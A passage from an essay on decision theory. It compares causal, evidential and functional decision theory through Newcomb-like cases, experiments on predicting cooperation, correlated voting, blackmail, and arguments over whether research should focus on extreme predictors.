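A commenter on Soares's argument separated these possibilities by imagining Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, as the predictor. In one version, Ekman reads everything you have written about decision theory up to a certain day and then fills the boxes. In the other, he watches your face as you choose. Your present thoughts can affect his forecast only in the second version, by changing your expression, and CDT can handle this ordinary causal influence. Many of the signals Soares lists, such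 as tone of voice and fleeting expressions, can also be affected by your present thoughts.

### When fear explains both the look and the act

Soares originally called a situation Newcomb-like whenever other people's knowledge was correlated with what you would eventually do. Another commenter objected that this definition was far too general because it would also cover the smoking lesion problem, which is the earlier story about smoking and cancer with a lesion in place of the gene. Most people who accept the story agree that the smoker should keep smoking, since quitting wouldn't remove the lesion.

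Readers find it hard to forget that smoking really does cause cancer, so Yudkowsky used chewing gum in a 2010 version of the smoking lesion problem. In his version, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which gives some protection against the abscesses.

| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

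Suppose 95% of chewers have the gene, compared with 5% of non-chewers. Then about 85% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 15% of non-chewers, even though gum lowers the risk both for people with the gene and for people without it. Someone who gave up gum because of those averages would lose its protection without changing whether she has the gene.

One-boxers also do better than two-boxers on average, although two-boxing pays more in each column of Newcomb's table. The two problems differ because a predictor who models the agent's reasoning would have made a different forecast if the agent had reached a different conclusion, whereas her reasoning has no effect on which gene she has. FDT therefore recommends taking one box and chewing the gum. EDT also recommends chewing the gum if she already knows from her cravings how likely she is to have the gene, which is the tickle defence again.

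The interview can be either kind of case. One comment suggests that a candidate's demeanour may depend on how much she minds being laughed at. A candidate who doesn't mind looks confident and might as well be bold, while one who does mind already looks shy, and boldness would only add to her embarrassment. An observer of many such interviews would see bold candidates getting jobs and timid ones going without, just as in Soares's version. But a shy candidate who forced herself to be bold because of this pattern would lose $10 and still not get the job.

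| What the interviewer's impression depends on | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model of her reasoning, made beforehand | Timid | Bold | Bold |
| The decision itself, as it shows on her face | Bold | Bold | Bold |
| Her fear of being laughed at, which she knows about | Timid | Timid | Timid |

The three theories disagree only in the first row. (In the last row, the candidate is one who minds being laughed at.)

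The same commenter applied this to trust. Soares knows at least two unreliable people who can't hold down jobs and blame bad luck. He thinks they would benefit from becoming trustworthy, since neither can act unreliably while seeming reliable. But a person's values may affect what he says as well as what he does. Someone who cares little about keeping his word may often talk about not wanting to be a sucker, and people may distrust him because of the talk. Keeping his word once won't make them forget it. The commenter concluded that a CDT agent able to modify itself would change its values in such a case but have no reason to change its decision theory.

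Soares accepted the objection to his definition and added the condition that, if you had been going to act differently, you would have leaked different information. This condition seems right to me, but it makes his main claim much harder to establish, because a correlation between impressions and conduct is no longer enough to make a situation Newcomb-like.

An accurate impression of someone's plans may still not predict her final choice. Suppose the hitchhiker reaches the city and hears an argument against paying that she had never considered. As another commenter noted, she could apparently act on it without having looked any less honest in the desert. A driver who reads her face learns what she intends at the time, but to foresee her refusal he would also have to know how she responds to arguments she hasn't heard yet.

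### How well do people read strangers?

The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in 1993. They put 99 students who didn't know one another into groups of three and let each group talk for half an hour. The students knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others in their group, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. A lone defector got $3, two cooperators got $2 each, two defectors got $1 each and a lone cooperator got nothing. Each student also predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

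Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and combined the results with those of Frank's team and two others. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who will cooperate, divided by the odds that he predicts it from someone who will defect. A ratio of 1 means that his predictions carry no information. The ratio was 0.90 in the first new experiment, which is no sign of accuracy, and 2.19 and 4.00 in the other two. The combined ratio for all six experiments was 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). The results varied a good deal between experiments, so the combined figure is only a rough guide to what would happen in a new setting.

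If we assume that predictors are equally accurate about cooperators and defectors, the odds ratio equals (p/(1 − p))², where p is the accuracy. This makes it easier to compare with the earlier formulas. A ratio of 2.19 corresponds to an accuracy of 60%, and the ends of the confidence interval correspond to 54% and 65%. In fact, players predicted cooperation too often, so they were better at recognising cooperators than defectors.

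The raw percentage of correct predictions is misleading here because most people cooperate. In the first of the new experiments, Sparks and colleagues found that students who already knew each other predicted correctly 70% of the time, which is below the 74.5% expected by chance.

People are therefore roughly the 60% predictors of the earlier calculations, at least when they have talked to someone who knows a game is coming. Whether that accuracy is enough for EDT and CDT to disagree depends on the stakes. It is far more than enough in Soares's interview, but too low in the 1993 game. If the other player cooperates when he predicts cooperation and defects otherwise, the earlier formula for the prisoner's dilemma gives a threshold of 75%. At 60%, an evidential agent values cooperation at $1.20 and defection at $1.80, so both theories recommend defecting. For 60% to be enough, the gain from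 mutual cooperation over mutual defection would have to exceed two thirds of the gap between a lone defector's payoff and a lone cooperator's, but in this game it is one third of that gap.

People predict each other's choices less accurately when they talk without knowing that a game will follow. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes before announcing a prisoner's dilemma. Two thirds of the choices were cooperative, but the students' guesses about one another were no better than chance. The shorter conversation doesn't fully explain this, because in two of the experiments in the combined analysis people also talked for only ten minutes and still predicted accurately, though they talked in pairs, which may have helped.

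A more interesting explanation is that the students in Manson and colleagues' experiment had no plans to leak, because they hadn't heard of the game when they were chatting. If people could read a stable disposition to cooperate, they should have been able to do so even then. The evidence fits better with people noticing an intention that somebody has already formed, or a promise that sounds insincere. That supports Soares's claim that plans leak. But when a plan causes the signs that give it away, an agent who follows CDT has an ordinary reason to choose her plans carefully before the conversation starts. For the same reason, nobody has to abandon CDT to get the advantage that Gauthier claimed for translucent cooperators.

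People who plan to defect also have a reason to get better at hiding it. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* considers an evolutionary arms race between reading others and deceiving them, and points out that either ability could gain the advantage. So the accuracy researchers measure among students may not carry over to negotiators or con artists.

### Why beating chance isn't enough

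Soares's amended definition depends on what a person would have leaked if she had been going to act differently. We can't determine this from accuracy figures, because a forecaster can beat chance using facts that her decision doesn't affect, as Mr. Psi did by asking about belief in God.

A larger online experiment shows how easily this could happen with real people. The researchers filmed 94 students just before they chose whether to split a sum of money or try to take it all, and 422 raters guessed what the students had done. In the first round, 86% of the women and 61% of the men chose to split. With equal numbers of men and women, a forecaster who predicted "split" for every woman and "take all" for every man would have an odds ratio of about 3.9, higher than the combined figure for players who had talked face to face. The actual raters held a rough version of this stereotype, and those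 whose beliefs about men and women were closer to the truth guessed correctly more often.

A woman playing against this forecaster gets the same prediction whatever she decides, and she knows what it is. If he cooperates only with people he expects to split, she can take everything without having made him less likely to cooperate. Her situation isn't Newcomb-like, even though his record looks better than most human predictors' records.

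To find out whether impressions respond to decisions, an experimenter would have to change the decisions. She could privately tell a randomly chosen half of the candidates that they will earn a bonus for acting boldly. Interviewers who don't know about the bonus would rate how confident each candidate seemed in the first minute. If candidates with the bonus seemed more confident, their plans must be affecting how they look. If they behaved more boldly but seemed no more confident than the others, the usual correlation would probably come from temperament.

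A second test would offer the bonus only after the interviewers had recorded their impressions, so that nobody's early demeanour could reflect a decision prompted by the bonus. A predictor could still predict those candidates' choices correctly if he knew enough about how they respond to offers, and he would then be much more like the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The experiments on cooperation don't test this ability, because they compare predictions with choices without changing anyone's incentives after the conversation.

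Soares also says that people usually handle these situations well without any special decision theory, because they care about kindness, honour and fairness, which changes what the outcomes are worth to them. In the 1993 game, defecting gains a player exactly $1 whatever the other player does. If betraying someone she has just spent half an hour with would bother her more than losing a dollar, CDT recommends cooperation. Concern for reputation can have the same effect. Sparks and colleagues suspect that students at one university never fully believe an experimenter's promise that their choices will have no later consequences for them.

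Soares thinks these habits probably developed because our ancestors dealt with the same people repeatedly, and that they happen to work in one-off encounters too. A defender of CDT can accept this and conclude that ordinary life poses few problems for her theory. Soares's argument is a bigger problem for an agent that follows CDT but has no sense of honour and no reputation to protect.

### Does one vote count as many?

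Elections are a different kind of example because nobody has to predict anybody else's choice. In the LessWrong discussions that provoked Mitchell Porter's complaint about extreme cases, Vladimir Nesov argued that voters' decisions are correlated, so a person who decides to vote is in effect casting many votes. Porter found this baffling and replied that other people's decisions have their causes inside their own brains. A voter's choice gives her, at most, very limited evidence about what similar people will do, and it doesn't affect them.

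Under EDT, even very limited evidence can matter if it is about enough people. Suppose a voter has N fellow supporters and expects a share m of them to vote, but is unsure of the true share. Let σ be the standard deviation of her uncertainty. If she regards herself as a typical supporter, any other supporter is more likely to vote given that she votes than given that she stays at home, and the difference is

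σ² / (m(1 − m))

Learning that she votes rather than abstains therefore raises the expected number of votes by 1 + Nσ²/(m(1 − m)), including her own. The table assumes N = 100,000 other supporters and an expected turnout of m = 60%.

| Uncertainty about turnout (σ) | Rise in another supporter's chance of voting | Expected votes associated with her decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 4.2 points | 4,168 |
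| 3 points | 0.375 points | 376 |
| 1 point | 0.042 points | 43 |
| 0.1 points | 0.0004 points | 1.4 |
| None | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, Porter is right that the voter's choice tells her very little about any one person, and Nesov is right that it goes with hundreds of votes. The number of votes depends on how unsure she is about turnout, so good polling would reduce it.

These figures are probably much too high for a real voter, because she knows more about herself than that she is a typical supporter. If she knows that she always votes, or that the campaign has bored her, she has already learned most of what her choice could tell her about others. The correlation also has to be stronger among her own side than among her opponents. If she is unsure about turnout mainly because of the weather, her decision to vote is evidence that her opponents are voting too, and the extra votes partly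 cancel.

CDT counts one vote in every row. FDT counts only the people whose decisions come from the same reasoning as hers, which could be a large group or almost nobody.

Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could collect. To find out what EDT recommends, they could ask supporters before an election about their habits, intentions and reasons, and then record who voted. They would test whether one person's turnout still helps to predict that of similar strangers after accounting for everything she knew about herself, and whether it predicts her opponents' turnout less well. They would need data from many elections, because a single election gives only one outcome of whatever moves supporters together. If no correlation remains, her decision counts as only one vote under EDT, as it does under CDT.

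FDT needs a different experiment, in which researchers could give pairs of similar voters, who can't communicate, the same randomly chosen arguments for voting or staying at home, and change the arguments from one trial to the next. Two people who respond alike to many arguments are more likely to share a way of reasoning than two who happened to vote in the same election. The results would give at least a rough idea of how many people a voter could reasonably treat as deciding with her.

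Neither experiment would force Porter to accept Nesov's conclusion. If the correlations were strong, he would have to withdraw the claim that her choice is weak evidence, but he could still say that strangers will vote or stay at home whatever she does. He also thinks we don't need a new decision theory to explain why people vote. Many people would feel bad about staying at home, and under CDT that can be reason enough for them to vote.

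## Should research aim at theories that succeed in extreme cases?

Mitchell Porter's doubts about voting were part of a larger complaint that people on LessWrong were building complicated theories to deal with superhuman predictors. He didn't trust this as a way to find the right theory for anything else. One reply in the 2010 discussion compared decision theory with physics, where thinking about extremes has sometimes worked very well.

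### Two analogies with physics

Albert Einstein recalled wondering, at the age of sixteen, what he would see if he chased a beam of light at the speed of light. Nobody could make that journey, but the question helped lead him to relativity. The theory changes even the way speeds add up. Suppose somebody on a train moving at speed u throws a ball forwards at speed v. In Newton's physics, the ball passes the station at u + v. In relativity, its speed is

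(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

where c is the speed of light. If u and v are both 30 metres per second, the two answers differ by less than a trillionth of a metre per second. If both are half the speed of light, Newton's answer is c and Einstein's is 0.8c. A physicist who thought only about trains would have had no reason to look for the difference.

Porter had thought of relativity too, but he preferred an analogy with particle physics. Many theories agree with the standard model, the well-tested account of the known particles, at low energies but disagree with one another at high ones. He argued that we can't find out which of them is right by thought experiment, so physicists have to start at low energies, raise the energy and see what happens. The formula for speeds illustrates his point. If we replace uv/c² with its square, the formula still agrees with Newton's for trains, but it gives 0.94c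 for the two speeds of c/2. This version doesn't give light the same speed for every observer. We can reject it because experiments have shown that light does have the same speed for every observer, which Einstein's thought experiment alone could not have established.

Decision theory similarly has too many candidate theories. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the same act when an act is correlated only with what it causes, and so does a rule that follows CDT except when a perfect predictor is involved.

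Another commenter replied that physicists start with low energies only because high ones are hard to reach. Decision problems are mathematics, the commenter argued, so we can calculate the extreme case directly and leave the separate question of how closely real people and situations resemble it to economists and psychologists. This is a good point about the calculations, and both camps agree about how much one-boxers and two-boxers win. But unlike a measurement that tests a formula for speeds, a calculation of winnings can't settle which theory is correct until somebody has said whose winnings to compare.

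### What does "better" mean?

The same commenter drew a modest conclusion. If somebody can define a theory that does better than CDT in the extreme case and no worse in normal cases, we should use it. Let W(X, d) be how well an agent does in problem d by following theory X. The new theory then has to meet two conditions:

W(new, d) ≥ W(CDT, d) for every ordinary problem d

W(new, d) > W(CDT, d) for at least one extreme problem d

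If W is average winnings, these conditions can rule out theories, but they are too easy to meet to pick one. For example, the rule of following CDT except against perfect predictors, and taking one box from them, meets both. Yet this rule recommends two-boxing if the predictor makes one mistake in a trillion, and it has no justification for the exception.

People also disagree about a blackmail case in W. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, in which someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone he expects to pay and no one else. If he misjudges one person in ten million, people who would pay lose about $1 on average, and people who would refuse lose about $0.10.

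| People compared | Average loss if they would pay | Average loss if they would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the blackmailer considers | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Only the people he threatens | $1 | $1,000,000 |

FDT uses the first row and recommends refusing. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because someone who has received the threat can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

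The disagreement requires an extremely accurate predictor only because the blackmailer demands just $1. If he is right 99% of the time, people who would refuse lose $10,000 on average, so FDT also recommends paying. If he demands $100,000, refusing has the lower average loss whenever he is right more than about 91% of the time.

*How to not do decision theory backwards*, a LessWrong post, objects to using a verdict such as "I should choose this action" to justify a claim about how to make decisions. The post also rejects reflective equilibrium, the method many philosophers use of adjusting verdicts and principles until they fit together, because it still treats verdicts as evidence. By this standard, it is a mistake to require in advance that a new theory one-box, or to reject FDT because refusing the blackmailer seems insane. But starting with principles doesn't produce agreement here. Yudkowsky's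 principle is that rational agents should win, and people who reject it usually do so because of what it implies about cases like the blackmail one.

### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, attributes the disagreement over Newcomb's problem to a choice between two experiments. He compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug, who changes one thing and measures the effect. In one experiment, we change the agent's act and hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the forecast. Two-boxing then earns $1,000 more than one-boxing. In the other, we change which decision theory the agent uses, starting before the forecast. Agents whose theory recommends one-boxing then earn about $1,000,000, while those whose theory recommends two-boxing earn about $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects, so somebody can favour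 one-boxing without accepting evidential decision theory.

Greene prefers the second experiment. Weakness, ignorance and bad luck can all stop people from getting what they want, and he finds it odd to count rationality as another obstacle. He calls theories designed to pass this kind of test "success-first". A fair test of an idealised theory requires that the agent's beliefs are accurate, that she can calculate without limit, and that nobody rewards or punishes her for the theory she uses rather than for the choices it leads her to make.

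The last condition answers one of Schwarz's objections to FDT, that it would do badly if somebody set out to punish its followers. Greene would compare this to poisoning all the patients who take a drug and concluding that the drug doesn't work. But his test does not always favour FDT. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, her decision theory can't have affected it. Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. FDT still recommends one-boxing in that case if the predictor modelled her reasoning.

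Success-first research can begin with ordinary cases. Greene takes his method from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, and two people who choose at random win half the time. Most people say heads. If 80% do, two people match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Schelling found a successful rule in a game anyone could set up, and theorists had missed it because they started with axioms.

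Greene also allows for tests under realistic limits on time and ability, in which the best theory has the best weighted average over a set of problems. Suppose a new theory costs k more to apply than CDT in every decision, gains G in each Newcomb-like problem and otherwise gives the same advice. If such problems make up a share f of all decisions, the new theory is better on average when

fG > k

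If G is $999,000 and k is one cent, the new theory does better even if only one decision in ninety million is such a problem. If none are, the new theory is worse, however small k is. So a sceptic could accept Greene's method and still reject the new theories. The argument would then be about how often the problems occur and how much is at stake.

### One clear failure

In another LessWrong discussion, a critic suggested that researchers test theories on real problems, such as what to do about the economy or what to have for dinner, instead of Newcomb-like ones. Someone replied that a good decision theory should be universal. On this view, Newcomb's problem is useful because it exposes a flaw in CDT that everyday tests would probably miss.

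Tests on everyday decisions could easily miss a difference between two theories. Suppose the theories give different advice in one decision out of 1,000. Someone who compares them on 100 decisions chosen at random has about a 90% chance of finding no difference. Even if she finds one, she may not be able to tell which theory gave the better advice, because many other things affect how an ordinary decision turns out. Programmers test software on empty files and impossible dates for a similar reason, since ordinary inputs can fail to reveal a bug.

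However, everyone agrees that a program has failed when it crashes, whereas two-boxers think CDT handles Newcomb's problem correctly, so they see no failure to explain. Greene raises a different problem for the search for a universal theory. He suspects that no theory does best in every fair test. If he is right, a theory's failure in one test doesn't show that a better theory exists.

The critic also asked for a practical problem that a theory gets wrong *because* it gets Newcomb's problem wrong. The proposed example was a share-trading program with thousands of near-identical copies running elsewhere in the market. If 1,000 copies sell at once and each sale lowers the price by a hundredth of a cent, the price falls by ten cents. A program that ignores its copies will predict almost no fall. But a program that follows CDT can still use what it knows about itself to forecast what the copies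 will do. CDT and EDT differ only on whether the program should treat the other 999 sales as part of its choice.

Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, explain why one false prediction need not be a reason to reject a theory. They imagine an economist who predicts which insurance policies people will buy, using a model that assumes people care only about money and always dislike risk. The model predicts house, car and boat insurance well, but it also implies that nobody plays poker with friends. Dekel and Lipman would keep the model, because the simplification behind the mistake has little to do with why people buy insurance. If the simplification were crucial to her explanation, the false prediction about poker would be a reason to doubt the whole model.

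Dekel and Lipman are discussing theories that predict what people do, and CDT's defenders usually claim more for it than that. If CDT is supposed to be correct for every possible choice, one real failure refutes it. If it is only a tool for ordinary choices, we can ask their question about it. CDT ignores any correlation between an act and things the act doesn't cause. That is harmless for somebody insuring her house, since her decision gives her almost no new evidence about whether it will burn down, but it is less obviously harmless in a job interview.

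### Theories with a limited range

In *Big Decisions*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2005) compares decision theory with Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or on the largest scales. Ordinary decision theory may likewise apply only to middle-sized decisions, and very small and very big ones may need separate treatment.

A blog post from Oxford University Press (2021) illustrates small decisions with a shopper looking at identical boxes of corn flakes. Weighing them up would make no sense, so she just picks one. Big decisions are difficult for another reason. Having a child or moving to a new country may change what someone wants, so it isn't clear whether she should judge the options by her present values or her later ones.

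These limits don't exclude Newcomb's problem. It has two clearly different options with values in dollars, and the agent's values stay the same throughout, so by this standard it is an ordinary middle-sized decision. Ullmann-Margalit's comparison still shows that a theory can be worth having without being universal. A causal decision theorist who wanted to use the comparison would have to limit the theory differently, perhaps to problems in which nobody has foreseen the agent's choice.

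Drawing such a boundary takes some knowledge of what lies beyond it. Newton's value for an airliner's momentum is too low by less than one part in a trillion, but we know this only because we have relativity to compare it with. Similarly, an evidentialist can say when it is safe to use CDT because people have worked through Newcomb's problem at every level of predictor accuracy. The boundary depends on the payoffs as well as the predictor, so "use CDT unless the predictor is nearly perfect" would be the wrong restriction. But engineers built bridges for two centuries without knowing where Newton's physics failed, and someone making practical decisions could likewise reasonably leave the boundary to others.

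### Time spent on fictitious problems

Porter also worried about wasting his time. He thought the hard part of making real decisions was describing what somebody wants, modeling an uncertain world and doing the calculations, and he didn't see how Newcomb's problem would help with any of these.

Wei Dai, who proposed a forerunner of FDT called updateless decision theory, has given reasons for doing this research anyway. He hopes to learn about the nature of rationality and philosophy, understand how AI systems with flawed ways of deciding might fail, make progress on puzzles such as free will, and put human rationality on firmer foundations. He does not expect to produce a finished theory for programmers to build into a superintelligent AI, or a proof that such a system is free of flaws, because he doubts that people will settle decision theory conclusively enough for that.

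Some of these aims don't depend on whether anyone will ever meet a perfect predictor. Whether a fully predictable agent has a choice is a puzzle about free will, and making the predictor less accurate may only hide it. Wei Dai also finds decision theory more tractable than most philosophy, because a proposal has to solve many problems at once and progress is easier to recognize. Unusual cases help by adding problems for a proposal to solve. He concedes that the lack of clear progress in recent years counts against his view.

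A commenter, Porter, objected that other kinds of research might serve the same aims. Wei Dai replied that he hadn't compared the alternatives when he chose the subject and wasn't arguing that more people should work on it. His reasons show that the research could be valuable, but answering Porter's objection would require comparing it with other research.

### Is a new theory necessary?

Porter suspected that CDT would be enough if agents also kept their commitments and cooperated with their copies. He thought these additions came from thinking a little further about the situation and weren't a new theory. Another commenter replied that researchers want to turn this further thinking into mathematics. Unlike CDT, "keep your commitments" is not an exact rule, because it doesn't specify which commitments an agent should have made or when.

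Edward McClennen proposed in 1990 that an agent who sees that a plan is best should resolve to follow it and then act on her resolution. Greene points out that in the usual version of Newcomb's problem she first hears about the forecast when she is offered the boxes, so she has had no chance to resolve anything. In 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed that agents should act as they *would have* bound themselves to act, judging by the beliefs they had before receiving any evidence. This covers cases the agent didn't foresee, but on a causal reading it raises the strange question of whether the predictor has already made the forecast. Binding herself to one-boxing helps the agent only if the predictor hasn't, and someone with no evidence doesn't know the date.

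Let t be her probability that the forecast is still to come. If the predictor is almost perfect, binding herself to one-boxing has an expected gain of

t × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This is positive when t is more than 0.001, the threshold Greene gives. The same formula applies to an ordinary causal agent who can bind herself today. She will commit to taking one box from anyone who studies her tomorrow, but she has no reason to do so for a predictor who finished studying her yesterday. FDT recommends one-boxing in both cases, so CDT with commitments differs from FDT, although they agree about all predictions still to be made.

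A later forum post accepts much of Porter's suggestion and renames FDT "commitment theory". It invites readers to commit as soon as possible to a single general policy of doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Anyone who keeps this commitment will pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, refuse the blackmailer and, in the Bomb case, take the bomb, but need not call any of these acts rational. Decision theory can remain an account of which acts are rational, while commitment theory is an account of when people should make their future selves act irrationally.

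A causal decision theorist can accept most of this. Earlier forecasts remain a problem, though the post plausibly replies that nobody has been predicting its readers in enough detail for this to matter. Whether people can keep such a commitment when their lives are at stake is a question for psychologists. Calling FDT a theory of commitment may end the argument about the word "rational", but, as the post grants, an agent still needs a way to work out what follows from her commitment when the other player is similar to her but not identical.

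### Judging acts and building agents

Christiano thinks philosophers and LessWrong writers disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Philosophers want to know which act is right, while people who design AI systems want to know what decision procedure to build. He expects defenders of causal decision theory to agree, if pressed, that nobody should build an AI that follows it, because building one would have bad effects.

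He applies this diagnosis only to updatelessness, the practice of following the policy that looked best before the agent learned what she now knows. He thinks the dispute over whether an agent should count correlations that her act doesn't cause, as EDT does, is real and divides both groups. Even for updatelessness, asking about design may not remove all disagreement. If the predictor has already made his forecast by studying the engineer's plans, an engineer who follows causal decision theory would see no benefit in building a one-boxer, but an engineer who follows FDT might still build one.

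Schwarz considers the engineer's question too, and would build an agent that follows CDT but cares about others. In his version of the copied prisoner, a woman and her clone each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. If the woman cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own, confessing means a total of ten years whatever the clone does, while silence means two if the clone is silent and ten if not. CDT then favours silence unless she is certain that the clone will confess. If she cares about the clone's years only half as much as her own, CDT recommends silence when she thinks the clone has more than about a 42% chance of staying silent.

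An agent designed like this would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz says that such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. He even allows that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in our world by following FDT. Anyone who judges theories by their results would count this heavily in FDT's favor, but Schwarz doesn't think a theory's results show that its advice is correct. So if Soares proved that Newcomb-like problems are common in ordinary life, engineers would have reason to take notice, but Schwarz could still hold the same view of what is rational.

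### Ideal agents and the second best

In *The End of Decision Theory*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson rejects an assumption both camps usually share, that decision theory aims to say how people should decide. He thinks it describes how a certain kind of idealised decider decides, and that we study such deciders because they help explain what real people do. He says we shouldn't try to be more like them, since much of what they do makes sense only because they differ from us. The explanations work when the differences between them and us are small enough to ignore.

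In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general theory of the second best, which explains why imitating an ideal can backfire. They showed that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting the other conditions may no longer be desirable. Suppose a factory has a monopoly and also pollutes. At a price of $10 nobody buys its product, and each dollar off the price sells one more unit. Making a unit costs the factory $2 and does $4 of damage to its neighbours. The monopolist makes the most profit by selling 4 units at $6, which is also the best quantity for everyone taken together, because $6 is the full cost of a unit. If the government introduces perfect competition but ignores the pollution, the price falls to $2 and sales rise to 8. This brings the economy closer to the ideal in one respect, but the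 total benefit, after subtracting all costs, falls from $8 to zero.

Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, gives an everyday example of the same kind of loss. An ideal decider in a supermarket would compare every can of chickpeas and take the one with the highest expected utility. The cans differ in small ways, such as a dent or a faded label. Suppose the best can is worth a cent more than an average one, but finding it takes a shopper five minutes, and that time is worth a dollar to her. By trying to maximise expected utility, she loses 99 cents. She would do better to take the nearest can that isn't obviously damaged.

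She can't solve this by first calculating how much calculation is worthwhile, because that calculation also takes time, and so does deciding whether to do it. Weatherson answers that she only needs habits that give good results for someone with her limits, and she doesn't have to prove that they are good. He adds that maximising expected utility is already a second-best aim, since the best choice is the one that turns out best, and people don't have the information to find it.

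Psychologists have studied whether people who always look for the best option end up less happy, and the results are mixed. Weatherson notes that even if these people are less happy, it wouldn't follow that any one of them should change. That person might be like a two-boxer who finds one box empty and would have got nothing by taking only that box.

The problem of the second best also matters for advice drawn from perfect predictors. In the blackmail case, an FDT agent does well because she refuses to pay *and* the blackmailer can tell that she will refuse. Someone might copy only one of these features. Suppose the blackmailer threatens half of the people he can't read, and misjudges one in ten million of those he can.

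| | He can't read her | He can read her |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| She would refuse | $500,000 | $0.10 |

The figures are average losses. Someone who would pay and is hard to predict loses 50 cents. If she becomes easier to predict but would still pay, her loss doubles to a dollar. If she resolves to refuse but is still hard to predict, she loses half a million dollars. She gains by becoming like the ideal agent only if she makes both changes.

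A defender of FDT can point out that if the blackmailer can't predict what a person will do, FDT recommends that she pay, because changing the output of her decision procedure wouldn't change whether he threatens her. The mistake is to copy an ideal agent whose circumstances are different instead of applying the theory to one's own. But to apply it, she has to judge how well the blackmailer understands her, and with these payoffs she should refuse only if he misjudges fewer than about one in a million people like her.
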